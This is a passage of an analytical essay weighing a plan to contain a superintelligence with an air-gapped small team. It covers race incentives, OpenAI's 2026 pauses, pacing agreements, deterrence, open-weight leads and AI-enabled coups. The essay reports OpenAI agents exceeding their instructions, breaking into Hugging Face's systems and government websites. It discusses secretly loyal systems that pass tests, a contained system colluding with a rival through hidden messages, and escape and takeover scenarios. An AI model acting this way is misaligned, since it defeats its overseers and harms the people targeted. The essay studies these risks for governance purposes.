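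*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) changes another assumption. In the 2013 model, a team that is falling behind can only cut its own precautions. The 2025 paper considers states that could instead sabotage the leader's project, and argues that this threat would deter any of them from racing for sole control, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The argument is strategic and has no equilibrium to calculate, but it reverses the role of information, because rivals have to see a project before they can threaten it. It also creates a problem for a team working in secret. An air-gapped building with a superintelligence inside would look much the same to a foreign government whether its owners were cautious or planning to dominate everyone else.

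In the model, every team also has the same accurate view of the danger, but real researchers disagree widely about it. A team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than it otherwise would, which makes it more likely to finish first. The winner would then tend to be among the most optimistic teams, even if the average team judged the danger correctly.

### Commitments and pauses at OpenAI

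AI companies have made promises similar to the team's rule, but much looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt that model's development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

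The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. This is sensible for one company, since strict precautions achieve less once someone else has created the same danger. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would set the level for all of them, with the rest slightly above it. A no-network rule with such a clause could lapse just when an outside rival appeared.

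OpenAI had to apply the framework in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It slowed development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. On August 18 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to better-isolated machines.

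OpenAI wrote that these steps came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the halt in the framework lasts only until the company has specified safeguards it considers adequate. Customers were using GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after the warning. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so high.

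Later that month OpenAI held back again, pausing training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. A week later, on September 28, it delayed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI never released that version, and brought out a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

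The September decisions are the best evidence that a company can show restraint under competition. OpenAI stopped training and gave up a finished model before it had any agreement with its rivals, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A defender of the fourth premise could add that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra and its leaders listened.

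OpenAI may have been able to show this much restraint despite competition because the restraint was brief and partly in its own interest. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the announcement and could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a poor product, so some of the delay was ordinary quality control. The shortage of computing power may also have made it easier to pause training. The new model may simply have met a standard that the old one failed, so the November release doesn't show that OpenAI gave in to competition. But nobody has yet seen what the company would do if model after model fell short while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

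Less encouragingly, OpenAI quickly resumed testing in early July, and its agents got out again the next day. Nobody has shown that competitive pressure caused the hurry, but the example matters because the danger was not yet public. The longer pauses all came after the company had had a serious accident. The team in the plan would have to show as much restraint before any accident, and keep it up for years.

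### Calls for shared limits

Many people inside the companies doubt that one company can hold back alone for long. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A day later there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

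OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a statement, it accepted that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to help the government and other laboratories prepare. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduced the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies and governments have to prepare to coordinate early, because it will be too late to work out how once they need to.

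Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. The 2013 model can quantify this incentive. Suppose five bitter rivals with no information agree on complete safety, which gives each a 20% chance of a safe victory. A team that secretly cuts its safety from 1 to 0.7 raises its chance of finishing first to 35%. Even allowing for the greater risk of disaster, its chance of a safe victory rises to about 24.5%. But if every team reasons this way, they all end up at a safety level of 0.4, where each has only an 8% chance of a safe victory.

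The temptation to cheat is small compared with what the agreement is worth, so a modest penalty would remove it. If inspectors caught cheats half the time, the penalty would need to be worth about 9% of a safe victory. It would have to come before the race ended, because nobody could enforce it against a team with a decisive strategic advantage.

By September people were asking for an agreement. Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui expected consensus to be hard to reach. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

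The most specific proposal came from OpenAI. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and credited commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. But they also want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same.

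They argued that laboratories need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, which comes close to conceding Vinge's point. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a check or a penalty, the proposal doesn't reduce the incentive to cheat.

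One suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed that each laboratory promise not to cross common limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached particular milestones.

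On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks the priority is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text, and ignores everything it later learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan pointed out that a limit on perplexity would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which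 has alignment problems of its own.

Outsiders would also need access to check any limit, and competition gets in the way of this too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Inspectors who see everything but publish little may be the best compromise, because they can check a rule without telling each company how close its rivals are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei has since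 argued for a law requiring such evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

So far the companies have shown that they will share data and pause for a few weeks, sometimes alone. None of these proposals has yet made a laboratory give up something its rivals went on doing. A binding agreement would help the team in the plan a great deal, since the team could keep its rule without falling behind its rivals. But the team can't create an agreement by itself, and it can't even join one if nobody knows the team exists.

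A shared no-network rule would be easier to inspect than a limit on perplexity, at least at sites the inspectors knew about, because they could look for cables and transmitters. But it would have the weakness Kaplan identified. Teams that couldn't compete by connecting their systems would compete in some other way, most obviously by getting more answers from them and acting on those answers sooner. A team that used to spend a month on each important answer might cut this to a week, then a day, while keeping the air gap intact. Inspectors couldn't easily tell how carefully people were reading the answers. Competition might then give the contained system control of what its keepers do, even if they still followed the rule.

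## A contained system against an unrestricted rival

The plan's fifth premise is that no outside rival can undo what the team achieves. Even if nothing gets past the barrier, nobody on the team ever opens it, and the members keep judging the system's advice for themselves, the world is safe only from this one system. Sotala wrote that a cautious group's success in containing its AI "may be of limited benefit" if another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free.

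A nuclear reactor that never melts down is a success whatever happens at other plants, because an accident a thousand miles away does limited damage to the people living near the safe reactor. A rival's unrestricted superintelligence could do harm anywhere, so even if the team contained its own system, the people living next door to its building would be about as exposed as everyone else.

### What a temporary monopoly would have to achieve

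In an online discussion, Sotala complained that writers on confinement rarely mention this problem. A critic replied that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already understood it. The critic thought that the world would be lost if several organisations each had an oracle for any significant time, and that the useful question was whether a group that had the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world.

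Sotala answered that he couldn't find this view in four papers that discuss confinement, including the one on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. The papers discussed whether confinement was feasible, which left the impression that it would be enough. The critic conceded that it was hard to check what researchers privately believed, and suggested that they avoided stating the view publicly because it sounds like asking to be trusted with running the universe.

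If the critic is right, containment only gives the team more time. While the team has the only superintelligence, it has to use the system's answers to bring about a world in which nobody can release another one. The most direct way would be to gain a decisive strategic advantage and forbid anyone from doing so.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, but they could still deter it with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even that deterrent and leave rivals subject to the state's will. The plan might need a strategic monopoly, since a nuclear-armed state could otherwise refuse to stop its own AI project. A team with no army would have to gain that monopoly through the system's written advice, much of which it couldn't check.

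The critic's standard may be too strict. A treaty that governments enforced could serve the same purpose without anyone dominating anyone else, and a monopoly that only delayed disaster by a year would still be worth having. The team also wouldn't need a monopoly if it could withstand an outside rival.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a reason to think that people could compete with an unaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means things like money or power that their holder can later use for almost any purpose.

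The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory. In some games, both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

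The assumption is reassuring when applied to AI. If hostile systems controlled a tenth of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly a tenth of the influence, because people with good AI of their own could copy whatever worked. Christiano offered the assumption for the sake of argument, not as an established fact.

For the assumption to hold, the people need an AI that is about as capable as the hostile one, works for them, and can be used in the same ways. The no-network rule prevents them from meeting the last condition. Suppose the rival's strategy is to run a million copies of itself, negotiate with thousands of companies at once and reinvest the profits within seconds. The team's system may be just as clever and describe this strategy perfectly, but the team can't carry it out without connecting the system. The team can steal only the strategies that people can follow from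 written instructions. The team also doesn't know that the system is working for them, which is why they wanted to contain it.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a difficulty that applies even without an air gap. He saw a basic tension between keeping an AI deferential to its users and having it succeed against competitors that defer to nobody. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and a deferential AI goes along with those mistakes.

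Christiano replied that an AI can defer to people while acting on broader instructions than, say, starting a car company. A user might tell the AI to make money and keep that money under the user's control, or more broadly to acquire flexible influence that the user can draw on, and let the AI choose the means. This may answer Wei Dai if the AI is trustworthy, but the team can't give this answer because it has promised never to delegate in this way.

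### How fast people can check advice

Checking every recommendation limits how quickly the team can act. If the team has ten members and each recommendation takes one of them half an hour to check, each member can check 16 in an eight-hour day, and the team can check 160. If two members have to approve each recommendation, the total falls to 80. A rival that takes one unchecked action a second reaches 160 in under three minutes. Over a full day it takes 86,400 actions, which is 540 times the team's 160.

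Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the two systems. One recommendation from the contained system might be the design for a vaccine factory, which would keep thousands of engineers busy for months without further advice. The rival also has to wait for concrete to set and experiments to finish. When physical work takes most of the time, half an hour of checking adds little to the total.

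In fields such as computer security, the situation can change so quickly that advice is out of date before anyone finishes reading it. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's machines. A team that learned of such an attack as it began, and spent its eight-hour workday responding, could act on 160 recommendations before the attackers finished. It would have to choose the right ones while its opponent kept changing plans.

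### How long a lead would last

A team that reached superintelligence first would have time to build influence before it faced a competitor. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much checking slows the team. Suppose influence compounds, like invested money, and both sides start with the same amount, but the team starts *L* days earlier. If the team's influence grows at a fraction *k* of the rival's rate, the rival catches up *kL*/(1 − *k*) days after its own start.

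| Team's growth rate compared with the rival's | Time to draw level, 93-day lead | Time to draw level, 240-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 837 days | 2,160 days |
| 50% | 93 days | 240 days |
| 10% | 10 days | 27 days |

If checking slows a team only slightly, it could stay ahead for years, but a team that grows a tenth as fast as its rival would lose a three-month lead in ten days. The model leaves out the possibility that the team uses its lead to stop the rival from starting, which would matter more than any growth rate.

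Leads of 93 and 240 days are realistic by present standards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. Between February 19 and April 16, 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored about 156 on the research organisation Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. The slowest was therefore eight weeks behind the fastest. The differences between their scores were far smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

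Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models vary with the test. *Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's estimates of about three months on average in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity alone in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

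Part of the disagreement may come from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on those with private questions. The private figure is probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work.

All these figures describe models that companies have released, and a secret project could be further ahead. Three months could also matter far more once AI is improving itself. Tegmark's Prometheus went through several versions in a day, so a rival that started three months later would have been far behind at first. But the rival could then improve just as fast, while the team would have to stop and check each new version. A lead of months seems most valuable to a team willing to give up very little of it to be careful.

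The team might not know how long its lead is. If it works in secret because it fears being found out, it should expect rivals to do the same.

Open-weight releases are a particular problem because nobody can take them back. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safeguards, copy it and run it where nobody can monitor it. They can also run it cheaply. For one simulated attack using a fixed amount of text, AISI estimated the cost at about $85 for the closed models it compared, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a developer ever published the weights of a superintelligence, the team would face thousands of rivals it couldn't identify instead of a few it might negotiate with.

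### Preparing defences in advance

The team could use its lead to make the world harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders don't need the best AI to do this. He was responding to a scenario that has one ending in which AI exterminates humanity around 2030. If the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by then, he wrote, the second-strongest could at least fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. On more futuristic assumptions, he imagined tiny air filters inside the body and instructions for adjusting people's immune systems soon after a new pathogen is discovered.

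This suits a contained system fairly well. It can design an air filter, engineers can test it, and people can install it without connecting the system to anything. The team would also have an adviser that could think about attacks much as the rival would.

The team would find it hard to get defences into use before the rival exploits what they reveal. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. If the team published a thousand software repairs, an outside rival might turn them into attacks before most hospitals had installed any. The team could share the repairs privately with large companies first, but each additional recipient could leak them.

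Surviving the first attack might not be enough, either. A country with well-defended computers and clean air would still face whatever army the rival's factories could produce. Buterin's filters would make sudden extermination harder, but they wouldn't by themselves prevent a slower defeat. They would help most if the rival had only a short time to act before governments united against it.

### Many friendly systems

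The team wouldn't necessarily face the rival alone. If most superintelligences worked for people, they might together outmatch one that didn't. The July break-in offers a small precedent. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

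*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that it is uncertain whether AI that works for people could stop AI that is trying to take over. The defenders would have advantages, including legal access to money, workers and the authorities' cooperation. But they would generally have to obey the law, while the attacker could steal computing power and hire people with money from hacked accounts. A private security system might have no right to act outside its client's computers. If the attacker's owner wanted it to take over and it hadn't yet broken a law, even the police might have no grounds to intervene.

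The attacker might also need to win in only one area, such as biological weapons. If there are five such areas and the defenders have a 90% chance of holding each, independently, their chance of holding all five is 59%. The usual remedy is to layer imperfect defences so that one covers another's gaps, but this works only if more than one layer covers the area under attack.

Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), is more pessimistic. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that good systems would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust the good systems enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or social resilience would solve this. The options he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or defending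 the world with friendly systems that people can no longer correct.

That last option shows that relying on friendly allies conflicts with the no-network rule. A contained ally would be as slow as the team's own system, so only systems that were connected and free to act could fight off a fast attack. The team would then depend on other groups to break the rule it considers essential, and to have built systems that stay friendly once connected. If people could reliably build such systems, the team would have had much less reason to contain its own.

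### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, might keep an outside rival from being built. A state's competitors could first covertly spoil its training run and, if that failed, go as far as bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to deterring one another this way, much as nuclear powers do, because data centres are comparatively easy to disrupt.

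If this threat worked, nobody would dare to finish an unrestricted superintelligence, and the team could keep its system off the network without worrying about its lead. But the same threat applies to the team. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers others if it loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control, because it could then dominate them. They compare the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A foreign government would therefore have a reason to attack the team's project even if it was sure the air gap would hold.

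The team could reduce this danger by letting foreign inspectors in and promising to share the system's answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend transparency about data centres, clear warnings of how a state would escalate, and placing data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But a team that did all this would give up its secrecy and perhaps much of its lead.

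Deterrence also requires states to know what they are deterring. Hendrycks and colleagues list several problems they consider open-ended rather than technical, including where to set the thresholds for an attack, how to watch rival projects, and how to keep inspections useful as AI changes. States may attack harmless research if a threshold is too low, or fail to act before a project is finished if it is too high. Bombing the building where a superintelligence started does little good once it is free and has copied itself widely.

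Small groups may be harder to deter than states because they are harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues propose limiting these groups' access to advanced chips by tracking where each chip goes. This would help as long as a dangerous system needs a large data centre. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the leading models within a year, so tracking advanced chips might delay small groups by only about that long.

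### When the rival attacks the team

An outside rival might also attack the team directly, most obviously to steal the contained system. A rival that already had a comparable system might prefer to disable the team's, because the team's advice would be one of the few things that could help people resist.

Isolation makes remote theft harder, but an unrestricted superintelligence could target the team's staff, suppliers and premises at the same time. It could study everything team members and their families have posted online, approach each person through a different stranger, and spend months building a friendship. It could offer a supplier a very large contract for altering one component. Human spies do these things too, but they need trained people for each target, while the rival could use thousands of copies of itself.

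A small team has fewer people to protect and could house them on the site, but losing only a few of them could halt its work. If the barrier needs two keys and only three members hold them, someone could stop all useful work by frightening or injuring just two people. Additional key-holders would fix that, but they would give a thief more people to bribe.

The rival may not need to break any law. It could hire away the team's best researchers with honest job offers, or buy the site's electricity supplier. It could also persuade a government that a secret superintelligence in private hands threatens national security. Because that claim would be true, the team would find it especially hard to rebut.

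The contained system could advise on how to resist an attack, but it would learn of one only when somebody told it. It also might not want to resist, since the two systems might do better by cooperating if both had aims that conflicted with people's. The rival could hide a message to it in material the team was likely to bring in, such as new scientific papers. The contained system could then give advice that looked normal to the team but made the containment slightly easier to breach.

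### When the least cautious project decides

So far the rival has been a single system that somebody has already released. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the danger of such a release rises with the number of groups able to make it, even if all of them have good intentions.

In their model, *N* agents each consider an action whose true value is *V*. Each wants to act only if *V* is positive, but estimates *V* with independent random error. If *V* is negative, each agent has probability *p* of mistaking it for positive. The chance that at least one agent acts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. This happens even if the agents' judgements are unbiased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who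 most overvalued the item.

Suppose that releasing a superintelligence has a value of −1, and that agents estimate this value with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would release it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent releases it is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that others could make the same discovery, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the likelihood of a German bomb now justified confiding in colleagues, and doing so set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he thought he had overestimated the German threat. A researcher who connects a superintelligence to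 the network because a less scrupulous group may be about to do so would be reasoning much as Rotblat did.

One remedy is for each agent to demand stronger evidence when others could also act. If the true value of acting is as likely to be positive as negative, and varies about as much as the agents' errors, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. This requires each agent to know roughly how many others there are, which is difficult if some work in secret.

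A simpler remedy is to let somebody else decide. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Agents can keep their own opinion of what would be best, but they act only as the group or an accepted institution has decided. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though not that person's own errors. Bostrom and his colleagues prefer that people defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone.

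*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite view, that acting alone usually does more good than harm. This may well be true of most inventions and leaks, since society can often correct a bad one and would have lost a great deal if everyone had waited for permission. The argument is much less convincing for a superintelligence that nobody can recapture.

Because of the curse, one project that breaks the no-network rule can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 95% chance of keeping the rule for a year. The chance that all ten keep it that year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the chance that they all keep it for five years is about 8%. For a 95% chance that all ten keep it for even one year, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

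The projects' decisions may not be independent. If all ten would keep or drop the rule for the same reasons, the chance that they all keep it could be as high as 95%. A shared law with inspections might have roughly this effect. Competition could also link their decisions, since one project connecting its system gives the others a reason to follow, but the first connection would already have done the damage.

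The team in the plan controls only its own reliability. If it became perfectly reliable while the other nine stayed at 95%, the chance that all ten kept the rule would rise from 60% to 63%.

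## The danger of resting everyone's fate on a few people

If the barrier holds, the members keep the rule, and no outside rival appears in time, a few dozen people will command the most capable mind in the world. The plan's sixth premise is that this is acceptable. People can object that the team may be wrong with nobody to correct it, that it may abuse its power, that it may have arrived first by being reckless, or that it had no right to take the risk. These objections need separate answers because honest people can still make a terrible mistake, and even a team that makes no mistakes can have acted without anyone's permission.

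### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Most institutions survive their mistakes because somebody outside notices them. If a drug company misreads a trial, a regulator, a competitor or a patient's lawyer may find the error. Hugging Face found the July break-in before OpenAI knew about it. A secret team on an isolated site has no such outsiders, so an error that all its members share can continue until its effects are obvious.

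Outside checks often fail too. The inspectors who visited the Birmingham smallpox laboratory saw its faults and let it carry on. An outsider has to see the evidence, recognise the mistake and be able to stop the work in time. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, outsiders would correct 20% of the team's mistakes. Showing them everything would raise this only to 25%, while guaranteeing them the power to stop the work in time would raise it to 40%.

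The team could appoint its own critics, for instance by having two members argue against every important decision. This should catch carelessness and some bad reasoning, but it would do little to test beliefs that people had to hold to join. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is not worth building, however good its air gap, would have turned the job down, so nobody on the team would argue that view with conviction.

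A bigger project wouldn't necessarily do better, since thousands of people with the same training and employer can share a mistake as easily as thirty can. The team mainly lacks people who can stop the project and have nothing to gain from its success. If the team ever gained a decisive strategic advantage, that lack would become permanent, because nobody could remove the team the way voters can remove a government that adopts a bad policy.

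### Using an obedient system to take power

The team may not mean well. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in their 2012 paper on oracles that people who command an obedient superintelligence could use it to impose their will on everyone else. Progress in safety research makes this danger worse in one respect, because a system that reliably follows instructions will also follow a tyrant's.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that nobody seizes or holds power alone. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops did not storm the parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, it would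 no longer matter if people refused.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier. The simplest is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of government could order that military robots and administrative systems be made personally loyal, and use them to replace staff who might object.

An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. Someone who helps train a system could make it behave normally in every test and in daily use, but serve that person at a critical moment. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them. One act of tampering might then affect several generations of systems, including ones an army later buys.

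The other factor is exclusive access, meaning a few people can use abilities nobody else has. A project that automates AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. Its leaders could then put the equivalent of a huge expert staff to work on strategy, hacking, weapons design and persuasion, while their opponents had nothing comparable. With that help, they might take over an existing army, build a force of their own, or gradually weaken the courts and elections that limit their power.

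The no-network rule removes part of this danger. A contained system can't operate robots or run a ministry, so the team would still need people to carry out its plans. But people can refuse only if they know what they are contributing to, and the engineers the Omegas hired thought they were working from colleagues' research.

Requiring two people to open the barrier doesn't address exclusive access, because the plan depends on the team having answers that nobody else can get. The rule also doesn't restrict what anyone asks, so a member alone at the terminal could turn the system against the others, for example by asking how to push them out. The team could require a second person to approve every question and keep a record that no member can erase. A secret loyalty in the system would be much harder to deal with, since an early programmer could have planted it before the system redesigned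 itself.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share strong capabilities among several institutions. The first recommendation fits the plan badly, because a system that wouldn't help a small group take power would have refused much of what the Omegas asked of Prometheus. If the team removed that restriction for the sake of its own good cause, whoever controlled the system next would also have a system without it.

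Careful recruitment may keep people who might abuse such power out of the founding team, as supporters of the plan argue, but the founders will eventually retire or die. If control passes through ten groups in turn, and each has a 90% chance of using it decently, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The founders could reduce this risk by giving up the power early, but they would have to do so while they still thought they were the best people to hold it.

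People who abuse the system could also lose control to it. Someone who seizes power with AI gets rid of the people who might resist, and many of those people would have noticed the system misbehaving. Without them, the new ruler would have to trust the system more than any careful team should.

### Who is likely to arrive first

The people who control the first superintelligence will be those who won the race to build it, and recklessness may help a project win. Suppose there are ten projects, five careful and five reckless, and each reckless project is three times as likely to finish first as each careful one. The chance that the winner is reckless is then 15/20, or 75%. Even if only two of the ten are reckless, the chance is 6/14, or about 43%.

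Selection can also happen inside a project. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, half of them seriously worried about what they are building. Each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the others resign, and nobody replaces them. After five years, about 164 worried researchers and 387 others remain. The worried share of the staff has fallen from half to 30% without anyone changing their mind, and the company's internal discussions will probably sound more reassuring.

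A team could reach superintelligence first without being reckless. It might have had a better idea, or started so far ahead that it had time for every precaution. The plan's team would also be staffed from the start with people chosen because they worry about the danger. Outsiders could judge whether the team had been careful if they could see its records, including what it had tested and which warnings it had acted on. But a secret team can't show them these records until it is already in control, when outsiders can no longer do much about what they find.

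Without such evidence, the team's claim to be better than the alternatives gives little reason to trust the team, because any group can make that claim, as the Omegas did. If five groups each believe they are the most responsible, at least four are wrong.

### A risk that nobody else agreed to

The fourth objection would apply even to a team that was competent, honest and careful. If the members think there is a 5% chance that their system will kill everyone, they may reasonably accept that risk for themselves. But they also impose it on about eight billion other people, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Those people haven't agreed to the risk, and they can't object to it if the project is secret.

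The Manhattan Project provides a precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the project's physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. They were right, but the people who would have died if they had been wrong didn't know that anyone was considering the risk.

Defenders can argue that the team may be lowering the total risk. If an unrestricted system would otherwise arrive with a 20% chance of killing everyone, a team that cuts this to 5% is doing the rest of humanity a great service. A doctor may likewise operate on an unconscious patient without consent because waiting would be worse. This argument is better than pointing out that people already impose risks on strangers, for example by flying aircraft over cities. Those risks are small, and the public can see them, argue about them and elect governments that will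 regulate them.

This argument is strong in a real emergency when there is no time to ask. But the team would be deciding for itself that both conditions held, using its own estimates of 20% and 5%. Other people could also have been asked, unlike an unconscious patient. The Omegas had years to tell somebody outside their company, but they chose secrecy because they expected governments to stop them. That expectation was some evidence that other people would not have consented.

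Tegmark's story also shows why good intentions and good results can't justify the team's power afterwards. The Omegas want to help humanity, and many people in the story might well end up grateful to them. But by then the Omegas control the news and the elections, and approval from a public whose opinions they have shaped can't count for much as consent.

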